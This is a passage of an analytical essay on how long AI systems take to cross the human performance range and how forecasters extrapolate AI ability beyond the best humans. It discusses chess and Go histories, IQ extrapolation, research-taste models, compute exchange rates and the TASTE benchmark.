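Even if design and performance were both settled, the third step could fail. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow ones have faults, such as a broken fuel tank, that may take an afternoon to repair because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already been done. An inventor whose home-made car is nearly as fast as the slowest might expect to overtake them all soon, but still has that design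 work to do.

Harmful mutations could produce such faults in people. The size of the resulting variation depends on how often mutations arise and how fast natural selection removes them, which one can work out for invented numbers:

1. Suppose each child is born with one new mutation that harms the brain, and that each such mutation a person carries reduces their number of children by 1 per cent.
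2. Mutations accumulate until selection removes one per person in each generation. This happens when people carry 100 on average, because 1 per cent of 100 is 1.
3. Chance gives some people more than others, with an SD of about 10. Among 1,000 people, the second most burdened carries about 130 and the second least burdened about 70.
4. If each mutation also lowers performance on some task by 1 per cent, the second of these people outperforms the first by a factor of 1/0.99⁶⁰, or 1.8. If it lowers performance by 2 per cent, the factor is 3.4.

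These factors happen to resemble the ratios Wechsler found, but other invented numbers would have given different factors. The calculation does not depend on how hard it is to design a better brain, so people would differ just as much whether the next improvement took engineers a week or a century.

Grace allows one exception, where the harm a mutation does is closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better mind. In that case, human variation would be evidence about AI. She also doesn't claim to know that mutations cause most of the variation, only that this is too likely to ignore. So her argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow.

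One of her readers asked whether AI systems might be poor examples of a good design, and so improve quickly. She replied that the best AI system is by definition the best that anyone has designed, and that it would be strange for developers to have a good design and only broken copies of it. That was reasonable in 2015, but there are now partial counterexamples. GPT-6 Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 came from different software around the same model, which is more like repairing a broken copy than inventing a new design.

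### How long AI took to cross the range

The time AI has taken to go from beginner to expert at a task is more direct evidence about the third step than any comparison of brains. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts 49 years, from 1957, when a program played at a beginner's rating of about 800, to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, a higher rating than any person has ever had.

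Both dates are open to question. The first comes from a chart that the roboticist Hans Moravec published without sources, and another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 by about 1950. The second depends on treating engine ratings and human ratings as one scale. The crossing would have taken 40 years if its end were instead set at Deep Blue's match victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997.

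*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts) cover two more board games. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) dates progress in a fast strategy video game. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers photo labelling, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks* includes limit hold 'em, a kind of poker with fixed bet sizes.

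| Task | Start | End | Years from first attempt to start | Years from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, rated above every person | about 0 | 49 |
| Go | before 1987, beginner | 2017, better than the best player | under 19 | over 30 |
| Draughts | about 1956, beginner | 1994, close to the world champion | about 5 | about 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | about 0 | about 20 |
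| Limit poker | 1997, above-average player | 2015, unbeatable | over 14 | 18 |
| ImageNet | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | over 14 | 3 |

The fourth column matters because Yudkowsky's drawing compares the human range with the range below it. In chess and StarCraft, programs could match a beginner about as soon as they could play, then stayed within the human range for decades, which is the opposite of what the drawing suggests. ImageNet fits the drawing well, since programs spent more than 14 years below the human range and only three within it.

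The end points differ. The StarCraft program AlphaStar beat a professional who finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so it had not clearly passed the best player. The draughts program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness.

AI crossed the human range on ImageNet quickly, but that range was measured from very few people. The untrained level is 81 per cent correct, the median of five people connected with the project, whose scores ran from 74 to 89 per cent. The trained level is the 5.1 per cent error rate of one annotator who had practised on a few hundred images. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts that error rate as average human performance and calls a system superhuman only when it makes half as many errors, which first happened in 2017. Nobody devotes a career to labelling photographs, so we don't know how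 good a talented person could become. AI had a much higher human level to reach in chess than on ImageNet, where the range ended at one briefly trained annotator.

In Go, the human range looks narrow or wide depending on the starting point. In September 2015, no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game. By March 2016, AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players, four games to one. Programs took six months to reach that level from just below professional play, but more than 30 years to reach it from beginner level.

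### Exponential hardware and steady ratings

Chess programs improved at about the same rate within the human range as above it. They gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006. From then until 2020, the best rating rose from 2902 to 3558, or about 47 points a year, though these later ratings come from games against other engines.

A reader of Slate Star Codex suggests why progress was so steady. Early chess programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth, and each extra move of depth multiplied the number of sequences. Suppose each extra move multiplies the sequences by 8 and adds 200 rating points, and computer speed doubles every two years. Computers then become 8 times as fast every six years, so the program gains one move of depth, or 200 points, in that time.

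| Year | Sequences examined | Depth in moves | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 4 | 1200 |
| 6 | 32,768 | 5 | 1400 |
| 12 | 262,144 | 6 | 1600 |
| 18 | 2,097,152 | 7 | 1800 |

The computer becomes 512 times as fast while its rating rises linearly. With the same numbers, going from a beginner's 800 to Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882 takes about 2.5 billion times as much computing. That is 31 doublings, which take 62 years if speed doubles every two years and 16 years if it doubles every six months. The human range in rating points is the same in both cases. The number of years needed to cross it therefore depends on how fast developers' resources grow as well as on how much people differ. A company that suddenly spends a thousand times as much on computing makes 20 years of progress at the slower rate all at once.

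Better methods can also shorten the time AI takes to cross the human range. Strong human players ignore almost all the sequences an early program would have examined. The same reader attributes AlphaGo's leap to its ability to do the same.

### Alexander's explanations

The gradual progress in chess and Go convinced Alexander that the common-sense argument for a narrow range was missing something. He thought mutations could explain why people differ but not why those differences seem so large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person. He considered three other explanations.

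The first is that human brains evolved for other purposes. A powerful computer that could run only the building game Minecraft could still do arithmetic if someone built a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it would manage only a few operations a second. Most people may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, while masters have learned to use more of the brain's real power. If so, a weak human player is close to the worst possible player, and a program passes that level almost immediately. Alexander had doubts because driving relies on the vision and movement that brains evolved for, yet when he wrote, self-driving cars also seemed to be stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

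Another possibility is that AI systems are rarely at a human level in any specific skill. A self-driving car may have superhuman reflexes but cope badly with ice, and the average of the two happens to fall within the range of human drivers. This fits the uneven abilities of today's AI systems, but Alexander found it surprising that such averages would fall within the human range so often.

One of his readers convincingly replied that people hold contests only where both sides have a chance. Nobody organises matches between people and computers at compiling spreadsheets or charming voters. The choice of contests also affects the crossing times. If a machine went from useless to unbeatable within a year, there would be little time to hold a series of matches and record its progress. AI Impacts acknowledges that the cases it knows best are board games and that it has not properly investigated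 arithmetic, so the table probably overrepresents long crossings.

Alexander's last explanation is that the human range really is enormous. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that reached 20 after five years and kept gaining 4 points a year would match the village idiot after 12.5 years and Einstein after 50, so it would spend three-quarters of that time in the human range. If its score doubled every five years instead, it would go from 50 to 200 in ten years. A wide range therefore means a slow crossing only if progress is roughly linear on the scale that makes the range look wide.

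He thought this explanation fitted the evidence best, but one implication worried him. Apes evolved into people quickly by evolutionary standards. If the gap in intelligence between them is so large, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

### Talent and training

A chess beginner rated 800 may be a brilliant physicist who learned the rules last month. The rating gap between that beginner and Magnus Carlsen includes the effect of years of practice, so it doesn't measure only the difference between their brains. Performance can also change greatly while brains stay the same. Most adults couldn't write a thousand years ago, and most can today because they went to school.

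Yudkowsky made this point on Overcoming Bias with a thought experiment. Suppose a virus killed so many clever people that the whole distribution of intelligence moved down by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, he argued, but some would be people who in our world would manage a fast-food restaurant. Teachers would have called them bright from an early age, and universities would have trained them. Some of the gap we see between physicists and restaurant managers therefore comes from society sorting people into different jobs.

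This weakens the board games as evidence against his claim about brains. It matters less for forecasts, because an AI system has to acquire both the skill people get from practice and whatever they are born with. AI Impacts itself acknowledges that general intelligence may not follow the same pattern as board games if training affects it less.

A better test would give everyone the same task and measure how long they take to learn it. In one experiment from the 1960s, subjects had to learn to pick the odd object out of a group. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the fastest group of people 138. The children needed 550 fewer trials than the chimpanzees and 622 more than the fastest people, so the two gaps are about equal. As a ratio, the gap within our species is much larger, at 5.5 compared with 1.7. But the slowest people were young children,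 so the result mixes differences in age with differences in ability, and a single old experiment is weak evidence.

### Language models and Yudkowsky's concession

Progress in language models is new evidence for both sides. By the estimate described earlier, the leading systems took 29 months to go from the level of average people to that of domain experts on closed technical questions. That is a small fraction of the time chess programs took, but many times longer than "weeks or hours".

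In 2025 a user on X wrote that recent years had shown the chart with the tiny gap to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". In his defence, he wrote that the crossing had taken less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history (about five years), and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and if the crossing began with them, nobody could know in 2025 what share of AI's history it would take.

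The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris drew attention to this exchange in a forum post. He had long regarded the village idiot claim as the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his allies being wrong about AI. Another participant objected that the essay was about how much room there is above human intelligence, on which language models have little bearing. Shlegeris agreed and called his reading sloppy, but Yudkowsky told him that he had nothing to take back. Yudkowsky's admission was about how long AI would take to get from apparently a village idiot to apparently Einstein, not about the room above Einstein.

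How serious Yudkowsky's error was depends on what he had predicted. A former employee of his research institute recalled understanding him to mean that AI would go from almost no capacity for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. The former employee also thought that many of the institute's other predictions from that period depended on this stronger claim. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that even a ten-year rise would look almost vertical on a chart of AI's whole history. That is true, but a government with ten years to respond is in a very different position from one with a month.

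Some argue instead that the slow crossing is peculiar to language models. Developers train these models to imitate text that people wrote, which quickly brings them to a roughly human level. Text from exceptionally able people is scarce, so each gain beyond that level takes new research. On this account, a system that learned in some other way could still cross the human range quickly.

METR's time horizons have doubled faster since GPT-4 than they did on average between 2019 and 2025. If imitation had stalled progress at the human level, one would expect a slowdown instead. Defenders of that view can reply that researchers worked hard for the recent gains. But researchers worked hard for the earlier gains too, so the effort doesn't show that the human level is a special obstacle.

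Another defence separates knowledge from intelligence. Language models have far more knowledge than any person, which may hide how slowly they learn. A person improves much more from 1,000 games of chess or Go than a program does. If models are making up for mediocre intelligence with vast knowledge, their progress is weak evidence of how far apart human minds are. Critics of this view point out that developers have had little reason to make game programs learn from few examples, since a program can easily play against itself millions of times. They also doubt that one can separate intelligence from knowledge of how to solve problems.

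Settling this part of the dispute requires measuring how quickly people and AI systems learn tasks that are equally unfamiliar to both. Exam scores can't settle it, because a model may recall answers that a person would have to work out.

All the crossings of the human range so far also happened while people did most of the AI research. AI Impacts accepts that its dates would be a poorer guide if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly. AI could then go from the level of the village idiot to that of Einstein in very little time, even if the gap in performance were as wide as ever.

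## Extrapolating beyond the best humans

Yudkowsky's line continued well to the right of Einstein, but it had no unit for how far a machine might go. Forecasters who want numbers for this region usually extend a human scale. They give future AI systems IQs higher than any person's, or estimate how many SDs above the typical researcher those systems will be.

### What an IQ of 300 could mean

An IQ of 300 is 13.3 SDs above the mean. If the bell curve held that far out, about one person in 10⁴⁰ would reach it. Only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so nobody could norm a test at that level. Test makers would have to decide for themselves how many points harder questions are worth, so a machine might score 250 on one new scale and 600 on another.

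The original age-ratio IQ gives a score of 300 a meaning for children, since a six-year-old who did as well as an average 18-year-old would get that score. But the score doesn't show how able the child would be as an adult, and the ratio can't be calculated for an AI system because it has no age.

Some parts of intelligence tests have natural units, which make extrapolation easier. Suppose adults can repeat 7 digits from memory on average, with an SD of 1.5. Someone who repeats 27 digits is then 13.3 SDs above the mean, which corresponds to an IQ of 300. By the same calculation, a cheap phone that stores a million digits has an IQ of about 10 million.

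Bostrom makes a similar point in *Superintelligence*. He writes that if we learned a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It might solve the kinds of puzzles found in IQ tests extremely well and still have less general intelligence than an ordinary adult.

### Hsu's 100 standard deviations

The physicist Stephen Hsu has suggested that people could reach such scores through genetic engineering. In Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, he estimates that a person with the favourable version of every gene variant that affects intelligence might be about 100 SDs above average. On the usual scale, that is an IQ of 1,600. His reasoning is as follows:

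1. Many thousands of variants affect intelligence, each by a small amount.
2. Their effects add up, so having more favourable variants always helps.
3. About 100 more favourable variants than average raise IQ by one SD, or 15 points.
4. Someone with 10,000 more than average would therefore be 100 SDs above it.

Coin tosses show why nobody comes close to this by chance. If you toss 10,000 coins, you get 5,000 heads on average, with an SD of 50. Getting 10,000 heads would be 100 SDs above the average, but if all 8 billion people each tossed 10,000 coins, the best result would probably be a little over 5,300.

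The estimate depends on the second step, which assumes that each variant adds the same amount regardless of a person's other variants. Hsu links this assumption to the bell curve of cognitive ability, since adding up many small effects produces a bell curve. But test makers scale IQ scores to fit that shape, so the scores would have it even if the effects didn't add. Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) objects to treating genes as knobs that can all be turned to the maximum, and to assigning someone an IQ of 1,000 when nobody knows what that would mean.

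Height shows how additivity can fail. Many genetic variants with small effects influence it too, and its SD among men is about 7 cm. A man 100 SDs above the average would be nearly 9 metres tall, five times the average. He would weigh 125 times as much, on bones with only 25 times the cross-section. Long before that height, another variant for tallness would do more harm than good.

Selective breeding is better evidence for Hsu's claim. In 1896, researchers at the University of Illinois began planting seeds only from the maize ears with the most oil. Over the next century, they raised the oil content of the kernels from about 5 per cent to about 20. If the SD among the original ears was half a percentage point, the average rose by 30 SDs, to a level far above any ear in the original crop.

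So the range of a trait in today's population need not be the limit of what its genes can produce. But the maize breeders had two advantages. They could weigh the oil, so they knew that the later kernels contained four times as much, regardless of how much the original kernels had varied. They also worked through about 100 generations and could discard plants that failed to grow, whereas Hsu's imagined person would have thousands of variants that nobody has tested together.

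### Research taste in the AI Futures model

Even if we knew how many SDs above the human average a machine was, we would still need to know how much difference each SD makes. Hsu's article describes an answer for physicists, a scale on which the Soviet physicist Lev Landau ranked theorists from class 1 to class 5. Theorists in class 1 had ten times the impact of those in class 2, and so on down the scale. Landau put Bohr and Dirac in class 1 and Einstein at 0.5, which implies that Einstein had about three times their impact.

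Some forecasts of AI progress assume a relationship of the same shape, with a smaller factor. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts how quickly AI systems will improve once they do AI research themselves. An important quantity in the model is research taste, or skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. A researcher with twice the taste gets twice the value from each experiment.

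The model treats taste among human researchers as lognormal. The researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, so each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5. The model applies the same rule to AI systems that surpass every human researcher, until their taste approaches an assumed limit.

Other curves fit the human range about as well. The table compares three that agree at the median and at the top researcher, with 3.1 SDs rounded to 3.

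| SDs above the median | Exponential | Straight line | Curve with a ceiling of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 (top researcher) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 14 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 51 | 9.1 | 5.0 |

The curves differ by less than a quarter between the median and the top researcher, but at 9 SDs the highest is ten times the lowest.

A low ceiling is plausible if good experiments are scarce. Suppose the best experiment a laboratory could run is worth 20 units, the median researcher chooses experiments worth 4 on average, and the top researcher chooses ones worth 14.8. An AI that always chose the best experiment would have only 5 times the median researcher's taste. It could do better by inventing experiments no person had thought of, but nobody knows how much better those would be.

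One reader of the forecast wrote that they had no idea whether someone 9 SDs above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good. The forecasters replied that the limit on taste makes growth slower than exponential in practice, but that an exponential is a good approximation around the human range. They cited a survey of 12 people as evidence, but said to take it "with a huge grain of salt".

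They used the survey to calculate how much taste rises per SD between the 90th percentile and the top, then divided it by the rise per SD between the median and the top. An exponential gives a ratio of 1. The median answer was 1.01 assuming a population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 assuming 100. A straight line would give about 0.7 when comparing logarithms, so the answers slightly favour the exponential. But they are opinions about human researchers, so they provide no information about the curve at 9 SDs.

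### How much the forecast depends on the human spread

The forecast depends on the size of the human spread as well as its shape. The forecasters ask whether improvements in taste alone would make AI research go faster and faster. Better taste leads to better software, which leads to AI with better taste, but new ideas also become harder to find.

The model measures AI progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. At the model's median settings, each doubling of effective compute produces 0.248 doublings of taste, but offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas would take 0.315. If taste alone drove progress, each doubling of research speed would therefore take about 20 per cent longer than the one before.

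The 0.248 is proportional to the logarithm of 3.7, the ratio of the top researcher's taste to the median researcher's. If that ratio were 5.3 and everything else stayed the same, the 0.248 would rise to 0.315 and progress would no longer slow down. With any larger ratio, progress would accelerate. Successive doublings get faster in 38 per cent of the forecasters' simulations. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) acknowledges that only some of the model's numbers rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

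Pay can exaggerate how much researchers differ. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* estimates that annual pay ranges from around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a superstar, a ratio of 600. But it calls the idea that some researchers are just vastly superior the "naive explanation". A company that spends $1 billion on experiments could afford to pay $30 million to someone who made them only 3 per cent more valuable.

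### Superhuman researchers defined by human gaps

The AI Futures model also uses the human spread to define milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" has the taste of the company's top human researcher. A "superintelligent AI researcher" exceeds the top researcher by twice the gap between the top and the median. If the top researcher is 3.1 SDs above the median, this milestone is 9.3 SDs above the median, where the exponential gives 3.7³, or about 51 times the median researcher's taste.

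To define these SDs beyond the best living person, AI Futures Project imagines drawing researchers from an unlimited number of parallel Earths. It then converts the AI's percentile among them into SDs on a bell curve. At 9.3 SDs, about one imaginary researcher in 10²⁰ would be as good as the AI.

This works as a definition only if human ability has no upper limit. If biology prevents anyone on any Earth from exceeding, say, 8 SDs, an AI slightly better than that limit would outperform everyone, which would put it at the 100th percentile and infinitely many SDs above the mean.

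Like DeepMind's "superhuman" level, the milestone depends on the size of the comparison group. A superintelligent researcher would typically be at 7.5 SDs in a company with 100 researchers and 9.7 SDs in one with 1,000. On the exponential curve, the larger company's AI would need about 2.5 times as much taste to qualify.

For superintelligence in general, the forecasters reduce this problem by fixing the comparison group. They imagine that everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance exam, had trained for the profession in question, and they compare the best human with the median person in that group. This removes the effect of how many people choose each career, but nobody can test that group either.

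### Greenblatt's exchange rate

Forecasters also need to know how many SDs AI systems gain as developers improve them. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that once AI has fully automated AI research, a tenfold increase in effective compute would add about 1.2 human SDs of ability and allow 3 times as many copies to run 1.25 times as fast. He calls the post more speculative than his usual work and says the 1.2 has "huge error bars".

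Part of his evidence comes from exams taken by both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He converted each model's percentile into SDs and found that GPT-4's lead ranged from 0.5 SDs (the SAT) to 1.9 SDs (a calculus exam). The five results he lists average 1.2 SDs. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, so the gain per tenfold increase was about 0.8 to 1.2 SDs. The table compares this rate with his other evidence. The last column shows each rate multiplied by six, because he expects about six tenfold increases in the first year after full automation.

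| Evidence | SDs per tenfold increase | SDs after six increases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | about 1 | about 6 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 in programming and mathematics contests | about 1 | about 6 |
| The Go program AlphaGo Zero during training | 2–4 | 12–24 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2–6 | 12–36 |

At his preferred rate, six increases add 7.2 SDs. He assumes AI starts slightly below the best human researchers, so it ends about 6 SDs above them, or 11 SDs above the median researcher in a field of 2 million people.

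Some of this evidence is weak, including the brain-size figure. An SD of human brain size is about 12 per cent of volume, and people with brains one SD larger score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in size equals about 20 successive increases of 12 per cent, so it should raise IQ by about 6 SDs. But an elephant's brain is about 3.5 times as large as ours, and the same calculation gives elephants an IQ of 150. Greenblatt gives this comparison little weight.

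He also considers a rule based on rank, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank by a factor of 20. An AI that was the 20th best researcher would become the best. After a second increase it would be the best researcher on 20 Earths, and after a third, the best on 400. After six increases, an AI that began as the tenth best in the world would be the best on roughly 10 million Earths. For a field of 2 million people, that is about 7.4 SDs above the median, compared with 11 under his other rule.

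Greenblatt thinks the rank rule may be more accurate near the top of the human range, which AI has usually taken a long time to cross, but may predict progress that is too slow beyond it. He expects that the best Go program anyone could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. This is a good argument about Go, but choosing research projects, unlike Go, has no fixed rules or clear winner, and programs can't practise it millions of times.

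His other method does not use compute. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few, and automated research then produces five years of ordinary progress in one. AI would improve by another 2.5 such gaps, or about 7.5 SDs if each gap is 3 SDs. However, AI may already be speeding up research while it crosses the first gap. If it crosses in one year because research is going three times as fast as usual, the gap takes three years of ordinary progress to cross, and five more years of ordinary progress would add only 1.7 gaps.

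### Converting better researchers into more researchers

In a forecast for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden convert gains in ability into an equivalent number of extra workers. Suppose a company would progress 1.5 times as fast if its researchers were one SD more productive, or if it had three times as many of them. If every further SD has the same effect, AI researchers 9 SDs above the median are equivalent to 3⁹ (about 20,000) times as many human researchers, and progress becomes 1.5⁹ (about 38) times as fast.

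One objection is that no crowd of average physicists would have done Einstein's work. Davidson accepts this, but says the crowd is only a step in the calculation, and what matters is that each SD keeps speeding up progress by the same factor. He assumes that ability can be converted into a number of workers and that adding workers always helps, and hopes the errors roughly cancel. Even if they do, the constant factor per SD is still an assumption, as it is in the AI Futures model. AI Futures Project considers parallel workers a much less natural unit than taste.

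Davidson's own check shows how much the factor matters. His preferred settings imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes researchers' progress 4 times as fast. When he recalculated this from a survey of AI researchers and Greenblatt's exchange rate, he got only 2.2 times. Over six tenfold increases, the pace of progress would multiply by about 4,100 at the first rate and 113 at the second.

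### Other ways the extrapolation can fail

Very few people are far enough from the median to show what an SD is worth at that level. A company with 1,000 researchers has only one or two people more than 3 SDs above the median. If the top researcher was lucky with one project, the estimated value of the third SD will be too high.

The AI Futures model also averages taste across the staff, so a researcher with 3.7 times the median taste raises the average by less than 1 per cent if the other 299 researchers are at the median. The reader who objected to the exponential pointed out that top researchers probably contribute much more, because they set the direction for everyone else. The forecasters agreed that the average was a simplification and said they had run out of time to change it.

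People and AI systems also improve for different reasons. Researchers differ in taste partly because they have had different supervisors, read different papers and seen different experiments fail. An AI trained with ten times as much computing power may or may not gain that kind of experience. Another reader of the forecast suggested that taste also goes out of date as a field moves on. If so, even an AI that had absorbed every textbook would need new experimental results to keep its judgement up to date.

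Some tasks limit how much extra ability can help. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the right moves never loses, so even an AI 50 SDs above the average adult could only draw with that child. Most fields of research are far from such a limit, but Greenblatt thinks it plausible that returns to ability fall sharply just beyond the human range, even if they show no sign of falling within it.

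Bottlenecks can also hold back a superhuman researcher, as Amdahl's law predicts. Better research taste makes a month-long training run more valuable but doesn't make it finish sooner.

### What TASTE can test

Researchers have begun to measure taste in AI systems directly. In 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. They built the test as follows:

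1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions.
2. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least 2 points apart. This left 92 pairs.

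Scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion matched these preferences 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60 per cent of the time, only just above the range expected from guessing, which is about 40 to 60 per cent for 92 pairs. The other models were all within that range.

Some of Fable 5's errors may come from misunderstanding the task. Anthropic, which published the work, reports that it was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the 60 per cent come from comparable runs, Fable 5 was right on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, far fewer than guessing would give. On those pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more closely, though the instructions told them not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points.

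The human figure also reflects discussion within pairs of researchers, which the models did not have. Before discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair only 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. When a reader raised the models' lack of discussion in the comments on *TASTE*, one of the researchers behind the test conceded that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. He had left out this qualification because the researchers spent less than an hour on each label.

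TASTE can show whether a model is approaching these researchers' judgement, which would help a laboratory that wants AI to screen proposals, but not how far a model has surpassed them. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better and each expert independently picks it 87 per cent of the time. Two experts would agree on 77 per cent of pairs, and a perfect judge would agree with an expert on 87 per cent. An AI slightly better than these experts and one 9 SDs better would both score between 77 and 87 per cent, a range of about nine pairs.

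The test also can't measure the value of better taste, because nobody carried out the proposals. A study could do so by having median researchers, top researchers and AI systems choose experiments from the same list, running all the experiments with equal budgets, and comparing the results. This would replace the survey of 12 people with data on the human range. If an AI's choices led to better results than the best people's, the study would also provide the first measurement beyond that range.
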